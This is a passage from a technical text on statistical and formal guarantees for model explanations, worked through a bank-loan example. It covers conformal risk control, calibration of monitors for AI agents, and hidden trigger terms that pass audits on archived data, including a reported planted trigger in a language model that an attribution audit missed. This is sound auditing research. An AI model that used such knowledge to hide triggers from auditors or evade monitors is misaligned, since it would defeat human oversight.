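So far we have treated each explanation as either right or wrong, but a set of highlighted words can be partly right, for example when it includes four of the five words that mattered. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the rank argument to errors of this kind.

Let λ be the number of words that the bank highlights, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the share of the important words in application i that the highlights miss. This loss is never more than 1 and never increases as λ grows. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

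[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. Adding B amounts to assuming the worst about the new application. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9. The expected share of important words missing from a new application's highlights is then at most 10%.

The proof compares λ with the value the bank would choose if it also knew the new application's loss. That ideal value depends on all n + 1 applications in the same way, so under exchangeability the new application's expected loss at that value is the average over all of them, which is at most α. Because the bank assumed the worst about the new application, λ is at least as large as the ideal value. A larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss at λ is also at most α.

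Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. The limit of 9 on the total loss then allows 9 misses among the 99 calibration cases, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where a model marks the pixels that belong to the polyp. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the model missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp's pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data. Marking pixels is similar to highlighting words. The guarantee limits only what the highlights leave out, so highlighting the whole application would meet any target.

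The share of highlighted words that are irrelevant is harder to control. It can rise or fall as the bank highlights more words, so the last step of the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses for which the method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any larger one, but this makes the method very conservative if the loss varies a lot.

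*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the original repair for non-monotone losses with one that smooths out only the average loss. The alternative gives a lower risk curve, but its rule for choosing λ lacks the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows in two steps that a steadily falling loss makes the choice of λ stable and that this stability is enough for the guarantee. The guarantee can therefore also hold for other losses if adding or removing a single case has little effect on the result.

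Like the share of irrelevant words, selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a filter accepts ten explanations and one is unfaithful, its error rate is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes five of the faithful ones raises the error rate to 20%. The bank could instead control the share of all explanations that are both accepted and unfaithful, which does not rise as the threshold gets stricter. But if that share is 5% and the filter accepts 30% of explanations, up to one in six of the accepted ones could be unfaithful.

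IntroConformal has a version of this gap. It counts a response as error-free when the filter removes all of its claims, and it includes these empty responses in the average error rate. Among responses that keep some claims, the average error rate can therefore be higher than the certified figure.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) drops the requirement that the loss fall steadily. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

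1. List the candidate thresholds. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk is above the target α.
2. Calculate a p-value for each threshold, which is a limit on how likely such good calibration results would be if the hypothesis were true.
3. Keep the thresholds that pass a procedure, such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing, that holds the chance of even one false pass to δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that remains meets the target. The bank can therefore choose the one with the highest acceptance rate without a further correction. Besides the selective risk bound above, this method can control two risks together, for example with one threshold for whether to release an attribution and another for how many words to highlight.

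Learn then Test limits, with a stated confidence, the risk of the specific threshold the bank chose. It assumes that the cases are independent and come from a single source. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, but it limits the expected loss averaged over possible calibration sets.

The way we calculate the p-value can decide the outcome. For 12 errors among 300 accepted explanations and a target of 10%, Hoeffding's inequality gives

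p = exp(−2 × 300 × (0.10 − 0.04)²) ≈ 0.12

which is too high to certify the threshold at 95% confidence. The exact binomial p-value for the same data is about 0.0001. The exact calculation applies only when each explanation is simply right or wrong, so for partial errors the bank needs Hoeffding's inequality or something sharper.

Kotte measured the difference on language models that answered questions, classified texts or extracted data from them. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, a Hoeffding bound certified 51 at targets stricter than 20%. A bound that also uses the variance of the errors certified 72, and a method based on betting against the hypothesis certified 80. Most combinations failed with every method, which fits the minimum abstention formula, because the models' error rates before filtering were usually far above the targets.

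### How many harmless cases a monitor needs

A probe that flags harmful refusals needs a limit on its false-alarm rate, and to get one the bank has to calibrate on harmless refusals. The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among those refusals, and the probe then raises an alarm only for scores above it.

Suppose the bank has m independent harmless refusals. The true false-alarm rate at this threshold exceeds α only if all m scores happened to miss the top α of the distribution of harmless scores. The probability of that is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For the limit to hold with confidence 1 − δ, this probability must be no more than δ, so

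m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 harmless cases, a 5% limit requires 59, and a 1% limit requires 299. With fewer cases, no score in the calibration set is high enough to serve as a certified threshold. The same minimums apply to selective risk, so a bank needs at least 59 accepted explanations, all faithful, to certify a selective risk of 5%.

The conformal method needs far less data to give an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, only 19 harmless cases, but this rate is again an average over calibration sets. For a particular set of 19, the chance that the true rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

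Neither rule guarantees that the monitor will detect anything. The highest harmless score may be above most of the harmful ones, particularly if one harmless refusal is unusual. With 93 harmless cases, the bank can use the second-highest score for the same 5% limit, which lowers the threshold and may raise the detection rate. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a system with a conformal threshold and a 10% false-alarm limit caught 70% of toxic online comments. The calibration did not guarantee that detection rate, which came from the quality of the classifier.

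These confidence statements also require the harmless cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the rule to monitors for AI agents, which may attempt the same task many times. Ten attempts at one task count as one case, because people have to deal with a false alarm once per task. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is about 40%.

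One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. The chance that all 23 would fall outside the top 10% of scores is about 9%, which exceeds the 5% allowed at 95% confidence. Even a 10% limit therefore could not be guaranteed, and the monitor had to abstain. The strictest limit that 23 cases could have supported is about 12%.

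## Theory: why the guarantee stops short of the single case

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Of these, 950 are ordinary, and 931 of their explanations (98%) are faithful. The other 50 are unusual, and only 10 of their explanations (20%) are faithful. Overall, 94.1% of the explanations are faithful, so a certificate that at least 90% are faithful is correct, even though four in five explanations of unusual applications are unfaithful. If a baker who keeps a temple's accounts counts as unusual, the certificate gives the auditor little reason to trust the explanation in the baker's file.

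Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over all cases, and conditional if it holds for each kind of case or even each individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far each patient's blood pressure will fall. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of the patients under 25. Standard conformal prediction gives only the marginal guarantee. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) points out that it does not directly assure anyone that "this particular prediction" is reliable.

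### No useful method can promise 90% for every applicant

The auditor would prefer a method with 90% coverage for each individual application, whatever the distribution of applications and labels. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that any such method is useless. In Barber and colleagues' version, where the answer is a number, the ranges the method returns must be infinitely long on average, except for inputs common enough to recur exactly.

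We can see why by imagining two banks that are identical except in how they treat letters exactly like the baker's. The explanations of these letters are faithful at the first bank and unfaithful at the second. Suppose one application in 100,000 is such a letter. A calibration set of 999 applications then has a 99% chance of containing none. When it contains none, the method receives the same data at both banks and has to return the same set.

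The guarantee requires the set for the baker to contain "faithful" at least 90% of the time at the first bank, and "unfaithful" at least 90% of the time at the second. The two banks' data differ at most 1% of the time, so at the first bank the set must also contain "unfaithful" at least 89% of the time. It therefore contains both labels at least 79% of the time, and the auditor learns nothing from a set with both labels. When the answer is a number, the same argument applies to every possible number, so the range has no limit.

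The guarantee is easy to meet without any data. A method that returns every possible answer 90% of the time, and an empty set otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage for every applicant.

The theorem depends on two conditions, and dropping either one makes useful guarantees possible. The first is that inputs rarely repeat. If the application form had only three yes-or-no boxes, there would be eight possible applications, and the bank could calibrate on each of them separately. The second is that we assume nothing about the distribution. If we assume instead that similar applications have similar error rates, the bank can learn about the baker from applicants like her, and coverage for each input approaches the target as the calibration set grows. But this assumption is doubtful for a model that treats "6 years" and "six years" differently.

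A less ambitious guarantee would be 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of applications. The bank can achieve this crudely by raising overall coverage to 99.5%. Only 5 in 1,000 sets then miss the right answer, so even if all five misses fall in one subgroup of 50, its coverage is still 90%. Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs do not repeat, no method can do substantially better. A subgroup here can be any collection of applications that is large enough, including one that contains all the cases where the method fails. The crude solution needs at least 199 calibration cases instead of 9, and its sets are usually much larger.

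### Calibrating by group

The bank can do better if it defines the groups in advance. It divides the calibration set into, say, ordinary and unusual applications and computes a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so both groups get 90% coverage. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction.

However, each group needs its own calibration data. A set of 1,000 applications contains only about 50 unusual ones, so coverage for that group varies by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one calibration set to another, compared with 1 point for the ordinary group. If the bank used ten yes-or-no characteristics to define its groups, it would have 1,024 groups and need at least 9,216 labeled explanations for 90% coverage, even if the applications were spread evenly.

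Applicants also belong to several groups. The baker is self-employed, has a high debt ratio and mentions a religious organization. The Mondrian method does not handle overlapping groups, as *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) notes. Barber and colleagues suggest computing a threshold for every group that contains the applicant and using the largest. This protects every group, but one difficult group can enlarge the sets of everyone in it.

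How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can separate in every possible way. If each group contains all inputs within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. Under a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, Barber and colleagues show that a method with n labeled cases cannot beat the crude solution once the VC dimension reaches about 2n + 2. With 1,000 labeled texts, that happens at about 2,000 features. A probe that uses 4,096 activations has far more than that, so the bank could not usefully guarantee coverage for every cluster of texts with similar activations.

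*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) handles overlapping groups without always using the largest threshold. Each applicant's threshold is a base value plus an adjustment for each of the applicant's groups. To fit the adjustments with a 10% error level, the method penalizes a conformal score above the threshold nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it. At the best fit, about 10% of the scores in each group lie above the threshold, because otherwise changing that group's adjustment would reduce the penalty. The fit also includes the new case, with a trial value for its unknown score.

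More generally, the bank chooses a family of functions f, built from features of the application, and the method ensures that

average of f(X) × (1 if the set for X contains the right answer, 0 if not, minus (1 − α)) = 0

for every f in the family. If f is 1 for everyone, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for others, it is coverage among the self-employed. The equality is exact if the method breaks ties at random, and without randomization the coverage is slightly higher. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups defined partly by the label, so the bank could ask for 90% coverage among unfaithful explanations in particular. On average over calibration sets, the remaining error in a group's coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of calibration cases in the group.

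Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, applied the idea to language models. Their method samples several answers to a prompt and keeps those that pass a threshold, aiming to keep at least one correct answer. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold failed too often on hard prompts and gave easy ones more coverage than necessary. A threshold that varied with difficulty kept the failure rate close to the 10% target at every level.

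A second version of the method also certifies the particular threshold the user will deploy, if the features are bounded and the distribution of scores has no jumps. But the probability in that theorem is again an average over all prompts, so a user who wants assurance about hard prompts has to rely on the first version.

With all of these methods, the 90% still describes a group that the auditor has placed the baker in, not the baker alone. Coverage could be 90% among the self-employed and 90% among applicants who mention a religious organization, but much lower among people in both groups. The bank can add the combined group if it thinks to do so and has enough data.

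### Groups that cannot meet the target

Separate calibration may show only that a group's explanations are too poor to certify. Kotte's minimum abstention rate follows from a simple accounting of errors, which also covers errors that come in degrees. Let μ be the average loss before filtering, M the largest possible loss, α the target and p the acceptance rate. If the filter meets the target, the accepted cases contribute at most αp to the overall loss, and the withheld cases at most M(1 − p). So

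μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and therefore 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

For all 1,000 applications in the opening example, μ is 5.9%. This is below the 10% target, so the bank can release every explanation, including the 40 wrong ones for unusual applicants. For the 50 unusual applicants alone, μ is 80%, so the filter has to withhold at least 39 explanations (78%) to meet the same target. Even a perfect filter would need about 145 unusual applications to find the 29 faithful explanations required to certify a 10% limit at 95% confidence. Because only 5% of applications are unusual, the bank would have to collect about 2,900 applications in total.

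The filter has to withhold more explanations when each error is small, because withholding one removes less error. Suppose the loss is the share of important words that the highlights miss, with an average of 20% and a target of 10%. If some highlights miss every important word, M is 1 and the filter must withhold at least 11% of explanations. If no highlights miss more than half of the important words, M is 0.5 and the minimum rises to 25%.

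These minimums hold for any distribution. For language models that extracted names from news articles, Kotte found error rates of 24% for a model with 72 billion parameters and 42% for one with 3 billion. To meet a 10% error target, the models would have to abstain at least 15.6% and 35.6% of the time, respectively. Answers to one set of factual questions had an average error rate of 80%, so meeting the same target requires withholding at least 78% of them.

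Loosening the target helps more than refining the statistics. At a target of 40%, Kotte could certify 28% of the combinations of model, dataset and score in name extraction tasks, 13% in question answering and 19% in classification. Combining several confidence scores improved the ranking slightly but did not increase the number of certificates. The certificates require calibration cases drawn independently from a single source.

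### Identical predictions, different mechanisms

So far the calibration data have contained at least some examples of each group. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, consider a feature that never appears in the data. Their separation theorem shows that two models can differ in how they work and in how accurate they are later, yet be identical under every certificate based only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data.

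The proof uses a dormant feature, one that is always zero in the certification data. Here is a version for the bank:

- Model A: score = 3 × debt − 4 × experience
- Model B: score = 3 × debt − 4 × experience + 12 × temple

Debt is the share of income that goes to debt payments, experience is years in business divided by ten, and "temple" is 1 if the letter mentions a temple and 0 otherwise. Both models refuse the loan if the score is above zero. If no letter in the bank's archive mentions a temple, the two models agree on the score of every applicant in the archive, so their accuracy, calibration and coverage there are identical. Any test that uses only this data flags the two models equally often, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

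The baker has a debt share of 0.43 and six years of experience. Model A scores her at −1.11 and approves the loan, while Model B scores her at 10.89 and refuses it. As more applicants mention a temple, the gap in accuracy between the two models can grow.

Shakhovska and colleagues detect the difference by measuring how strongly the score responds to each feature. The sensitivities are 3, 4 and 0 for model A and 3, 4 and 12 for model B. They compare the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. Here it is 25/65, or 0.38, and increasing model B's weight on "temple" brings it as close to zero as we like.

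In the paper's numerical check, two models had the same accuracy (82.4%) and coverage (88.2%), but the similarity was only 0.19. When the dormant feature became active, the altered model's accuracy fell to 40.9%. A second theorem covers a feature that is nearly dormant, varying only slightly in the certification data. The models' predictions then differ only slightly, but their sensitivities still differ greatly.

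The paper calls this similarity "fidelity". It measures how closely a model's sensitivities match those of a trusted reference model, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model it explains. An explanation that attributed the baker's refusal to "temple" would be entirely faithful to model B, even though model B's fidelity is 0.38. The measure can therefore show that a mechanism has changed, but only if the auditor already has a mechanism to trust.

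Calibrating on explanations instead of predictions might not help. If the bank labels explanations by deleting words from archived letters, "temple" never appears in these tests either, and models A and B get the same labels. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, because a letter with a word that could never have appeared in the archive is not exchangeable with the archived letters.

### How far the separation theorem reaches

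The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature. The theorem also restricts the auditor to data sampled in advance. An auditor who can choose inputs could add "temple" to an archived letter, run model B again and see the score jump by 12, without looking inside the model. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that such failures cannot be ruled out before deployment if a vendor hides the model's internals. That conclusion holds under the theorem's restriction but is weaker for an auditor who can submit any letter, though this auditor must still guess which word to try.

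Access to the internals solves this problem for models A and B, because a linear model has one weight per feature and the list of weights includes "temple". A neural network can hide a trigger more effectively. Suppose model C adds this term to model A's score, where "charity" is 1 if the letter mentions a charity:

24 × max(0, temple + charity − 1.5)

The term is 12 if the letter contains both words and zero otherwise. On letters with neither word, small changes to the features have no effect on the term, so model C has the same predictions and sensitivities as model A. A sensitivity map computed on the archive would therefore miss the trigger. To detect it, the auditor would have to include letters with both words or find the term in the network's weights. Shakhovska and colleagues met this limit with a language model, when an audit of attributions on clean inputs missed a planted trigger.

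### Attributions that fit opposite behavior

An attribution can also mislead when nothing is hidden. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. Two popular methods have both properties: SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

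Consider two models that use only the debt share, with a baseline of no debt:

| Debt as a share of income | Refusal probability, rising model | Refusal probability, peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 35% | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| 43% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.51 |

For the baker, at 43%, every complete method gives debt a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models. But slightly less debt would help her with the rising model and hurt her with the peaked one. Conversely, if we raise the rising model's refusal probability at zero debt to 0.6, the score drops to 0 even if the model treats applicants near 43% exactly as before.

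The main theorem extends this to many features. For any two patterns of behavior near an input, there are two models, one following each pattern, that receive the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution to tell the patterns apart therefore has a worst-case detection rate no higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate, so it does no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood of interest, and that the models can change elsewhere without changing in that neighborhood, as ordinary neural networks can.

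A worst case over all possible models may be too pessimistic about the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and an experiment. They prove that the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of models drawn at random from a simple family of one-feature curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested whether attributions could be used to infer if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

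Despite the theorem, the score of 0.4 is an accurate comparison with an applicant who has no debt. It is wrong only if someone reads it as advice about small changes. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and all of these methods work for linear models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which applies to rankings of strongly correlated features. Its example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Retraining the model with a new random seed can reverse the order in which SHAP ranks these two features. A ranking therefore cannot be faithful to each model and also stay the same after retraining, unless it leaves the two features unranked. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties.

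A change in the explanation after retraining matters less to the auditor than it may seem. It does not make the explanation of the model that refused the baker wrong, because a different model can reach its decisions differently. An average over 25 models would be more stable, but 24 of those models did not decide her case.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and answering it by running the model many times. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near the baker's value, the auditor draws n random values within a distance δ and checks whether any of them changes the output. If the model ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If some value in the range changes the output by at least ε, the test detects this with probability

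1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is a limit on how fast the output can change as the feature changes. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five runs find it 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

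The probability in this test comes from the auditor's own random draws, so the result concerns this one application and needs neither a calibration set nor exchangeability. But the auditor has to know L, and the test covers only the stated range. Shakhovska and colleagues note that computing the exact limit over all inputs is intractable for large networks.

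## Proofs about a single input

A limit that holds for inputs close to one application can be easier to compute than one that holds for all inputs. A proof about a single input therefore shows that a claim holds throughout a neighborhood, which is a stated set of changes to that input. Like the test with random values of one feature, these methods need no calibration set. Some draw random samples, but only around the one input.

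### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces such guarantees for models of any size or design. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Return the label that wins the most votes.
4. From the winner's share of the vote, p, calculate a radius within which no change to the image can make another label win.

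The vote cannot swing far between two similar images because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, their noisy copies largely overlap. To see how far it can swing, suppose we move the image a distance r. In the worst case, the classifier gives the winning label to every copy on one side of a flat boundary, and the move heads straight for that boundary. The label's share of the vote then falls from p to

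Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The share stays above one half as long as r is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.15 and a 90% vote, R is about 0.19. A move of 0.1 could cut the vote to 73%, but the same label would still win.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the first tight version of this guarantee, meaning that no larger radius would be safe for every classifier with the same votes. The guarantee covers the winner of the vote, which may differ from the original classifier's answer for the clean image. We can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, so we have to use a lower confidence limit for it, and the radius holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

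### Highlights that provably stay put

Attributions would benefit from this protection, because changes too small to see can rearrange the highlights on an image while the model's prediction stays the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) extends the vote to individual pixels. The method computes an attribution for each noisy copy of the image and labels the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". It certifies a pixel's label if more than 75% of the copies agree on it, and otherwise abstains. Earlier certificates bounded only a single similarity score for the whole image, so they could not show an auditor which highlights to rely on.

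The radius depends on the 75% threshold and the noise level. Here it is 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one pixel can change by about 25 of 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels can each change by two or three. This radius covers faint noise but not the removal of an object from a photograph.

A larger radius requires either more noise, which makes the model less accurate, or a stricter threshold, which requires more copies. Anani and colleagues used 100 copies per image and 99.9% confidence. They could certify nothing at a threshold of 95% because, even if all 100 copies agree, the lower confidence limit for the true share is only about 93%. Raising the limit to 95% takes at least 135 copies, all in agreement.

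One study compared 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 photographs. With attributions computed for the input pixels, RISE and LRP had the most certified pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the effects, and LRP passes the output score backward through the network layer by layer. For Integrated Gradients, the share of certified pixels was close to zero. That low share does not make Integrated Gradients unfaithful, because a model's gradients may really change enough under noise to prevent certification.

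### Adding hidden features back

Gaussian noise suits pixels better than words, because we can't change a word by a small amount. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, build the neighborhood from whole features instead. They keep only the highlighted features, blank out the rest, and check whether the model's answer stays the same when they add up to r of the hidden features back. An explanation has hard stability if no such addition changes the answer. Soft stability is measured by the stability rate, the share of additions that leave the answer unchanged.

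In one example, the patches LIME highlighted in a photograph of a loggerhead turtle were enough for the model to recognize the turtle, but adding three more patches changed its answer to "coral reef". Each image had 196 patches, and a quarter were highlighted, which leaves 147 hidden patches and 529,544 ways to reveal three or fewer of them. For up to ten patches, there are about 10¹⁵ ways, too many to check one by one.

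An earlier method by some of the same researchers avoids the enumeration with another form of smoothing. It averages the model's output over copies in which each feature survives with probability λ. Adding a feature can change any label's average by at most λ, because the feature is missing from the other copies anyway. The gap between the two leading labels therefore shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature, which guarantees hard stability up to

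r = gap / (2λ)

The gap is never more than 1, so with λ = 0.25 the method can certify at most two added features. A smaller λ raises this limit, but the model then receives so little of each input that its accuracy drops.

Jin and colleagues instead sample additions at random and count how many preserve the answer. To estimate the stability rate within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

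N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = δ = 0.1, this is 150 runs of the model, however many features the input has. The method also works on the original model without any smoothing. On 2,000 images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them did better than random highlights. On about 10,650 short texts, the methods were hard to tell apart.

Jin and colleagues also use the samples to certify hard stability, but the certificate is weaker than the name suggests. If 22 random additions all preserve the answer, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. Suppose the highlights leave out 40 words of a letter, and one of those words reverses the answer whenever we add it back. Only about 7% of the additions of up to three words include it, so the stability rate is still 93%, and 22 random draws would miss the word about one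 time in five. 150 draws would almost certainly include it, but they could still miss a rarer trigger. They acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough when someone deliberately chooses the change.

Like other deletion tests, the test also relies on blanked-out inputs, so it is weak when the model has never seen such inputs. Some models already defend against attacks by voting over random subsets of the input. For these models, *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) reuses the votes to compute attributions with provable protection against certain attacks.

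### Features that force the answer

A logic-based explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the values of the other features. Dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. The claim behind an anchor is similar, but it covers only a stated percentage of redrawn inputs and is based on samples.

To find such a set, we start with all the features and try to release them one at a time. Consider model B from the example of the dormant feature. It scores applicants at 3 × debt − 4 × experience + 12 × temple and refuses those above zero. Suppose debt can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and no applicant has more than 25 years in business, so experience is at most 2.5. For the baker, the steps are:

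1. Release debt. The lowest possible score is 12 − 2.4 = 9.6, which is still a refusal, so debt is unnecessary.
2. Release experience as well. The lowest possible score is 12 − 10 = 2, still a refusal, so experience is unnecessary too.
3. Release "temple". Some applicants now score below zero, so "temple" has to stay.

The explanation is "temple" alone. The procedure finds it even though no letter in the bank's archive contained the word, because it considers every permitted value instead of a sample of letters. It would even expose model C, whose hidden term takes effect only when a letter contains both "temple" and "charity", from a letter with neither word. The values that force an approval of that letter must include the absence of one of the two words, because otherwise a letter with both would be a counterexample.

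For larger models, a program called a solver does this work. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes the procedure for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an if-then rule. The solver searches for an input that has the fixed feature values and satisfies all the rules but receives the opposite decision. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the fixed values are sufficient.

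Their main finding is that this guarantee can hide how close a decision was. In the example above, the baker's score is 10.89, but "temple" alone guarantees a score of only 2, so the same explanation would cover a much less certain refusal. Chagas and colleagues use the solver to find the least confident case that an explanation covers, and take that case's confidence as the explanation's guaranteed minimum.

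In one case from a census dataset about income, a model was 98% confident in its answer. Five features, including age and occupation, were enough to guarantee that answer, but only with a minimum confidence of 51%. When Chagas and colleagues required a higher minimum confidence, the solver found six features that guaranteed 89%. These included marital status and working hours, but not age or occupation.

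This pattern held on average across four datasets, with 100 cases from each class. For emails in the positive class of a spam dataset, the model's mean confidence was 92%, but the explanations guaranteed a confidence of only 52%. Raising the guarantee to 89% increased their average length from about 13 features to 19, out of 57. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the researchers found an explanation of the same length with a better guarantee. All the experiments used boosted trees with two possible answers.

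The census example also shows that one decision can have several correct logic-based explanations. An auditor who saw only the set with age and occupation would not learn that marital status and other features could guarantee the same decision without age or occupation. The solver may also include features that are needed only to cover applicants who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in business. Researchers can instead calibrate feature sets statistically, but this again guarantees only a long-run rate.

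### Verifying parts of a language model

Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. For larger networks, researchers therefore use verifiers whose bounds are always valid but may be looser than necessary, or they verify only a small part of the model, such as a circuit, which is a subset of components that produces a particular behavior.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on a specified set of inputs. It does not try to verify whole language models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses randomized smoothing to certify which components stay in a circuit after limited edits to the dataset used to find it. This guarantee applies to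 the discovery procedure and does not certify the explanation of a single decision.

Many explanations of language models come from a stand-in network instead of the model itself. The model's own neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network with many more units, called features, of which only a few are active for any input, and give each feature a label such as "debt". There are two common kinds:

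- A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, converts them into a few active features, and reconstructs the same activations from those features.
- A transcoder takes the input to the part of a layer that processes each word separately, known as the MLP, and uses its features to reproduce the MLP's output.

The labels of the active features serve as the explanation, but they describe the stand-in, so they are useful only if it matches the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify how closely it does. They paraphrase a sentence in many ways, record the activations h at one layer, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. A stand-in is δ-equivalent to the model on that box if, for every h in the box and every coordinate of the output,

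|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for a transcoder

The verifier runs the whole box through the model's computation and the stand-in at once, and computes a range that contains every possible difference between them. This gives an upper bound on the largest gap. Searching the box for the point with the largest gap gives a lower bound, because the largest gap must be at least as big as any gap the search finds.

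For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the verified gap for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1. The gap grew in later layers, to the point where Ladner and Althoff considered the features arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully. The lower bounds rose too, so loose bounds do not explain the growth. Training the stand-in to keep its error small over the whole box cut the verified bound at layer 6 by about 90%. The median bound after this training was still about 50, even though the typical box extended only about 0.7 in each direction.

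### Which features survive a paraphrase

Even a small gap would not guarantee that the same features stay active. Ladner and Althoff compare the 20 strongest features before and after a change. They divide the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Identical lists score 1, and two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

They searched each box for the point with the lowest overlap. With boxes built from single-synonym changes, the overlap at the worst layer was 0.27 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, so only 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. With boxes built from full rewordings, it was 0.05, or about 2 features. The other eight stand-ins, across five models in all, had higher worst-layer overlaps, from 0.37 to 0.70 for single synonyms and from 0.12 to 0.38 for full rewordings. These figures are upper bounds on the lowest overlap in each box, since a better search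 might find a lower one. But the boxes also contain combinations of activations that no actual paraphrase may produce, so the overlap for real sentences could be higher.

A proof that a feature stays in the top 20 must cover every point in the box. For example, if a feature's value is 2a − b, where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the value can range from 1.2 to 1.8. The feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach 1.2. On GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, even after the additional training.

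The other 17 or 18 features do not necessarily disappear, because their competitors may not all be able to reach their highest values at the same point. When the features do change, the stand-in is not always the cause. GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

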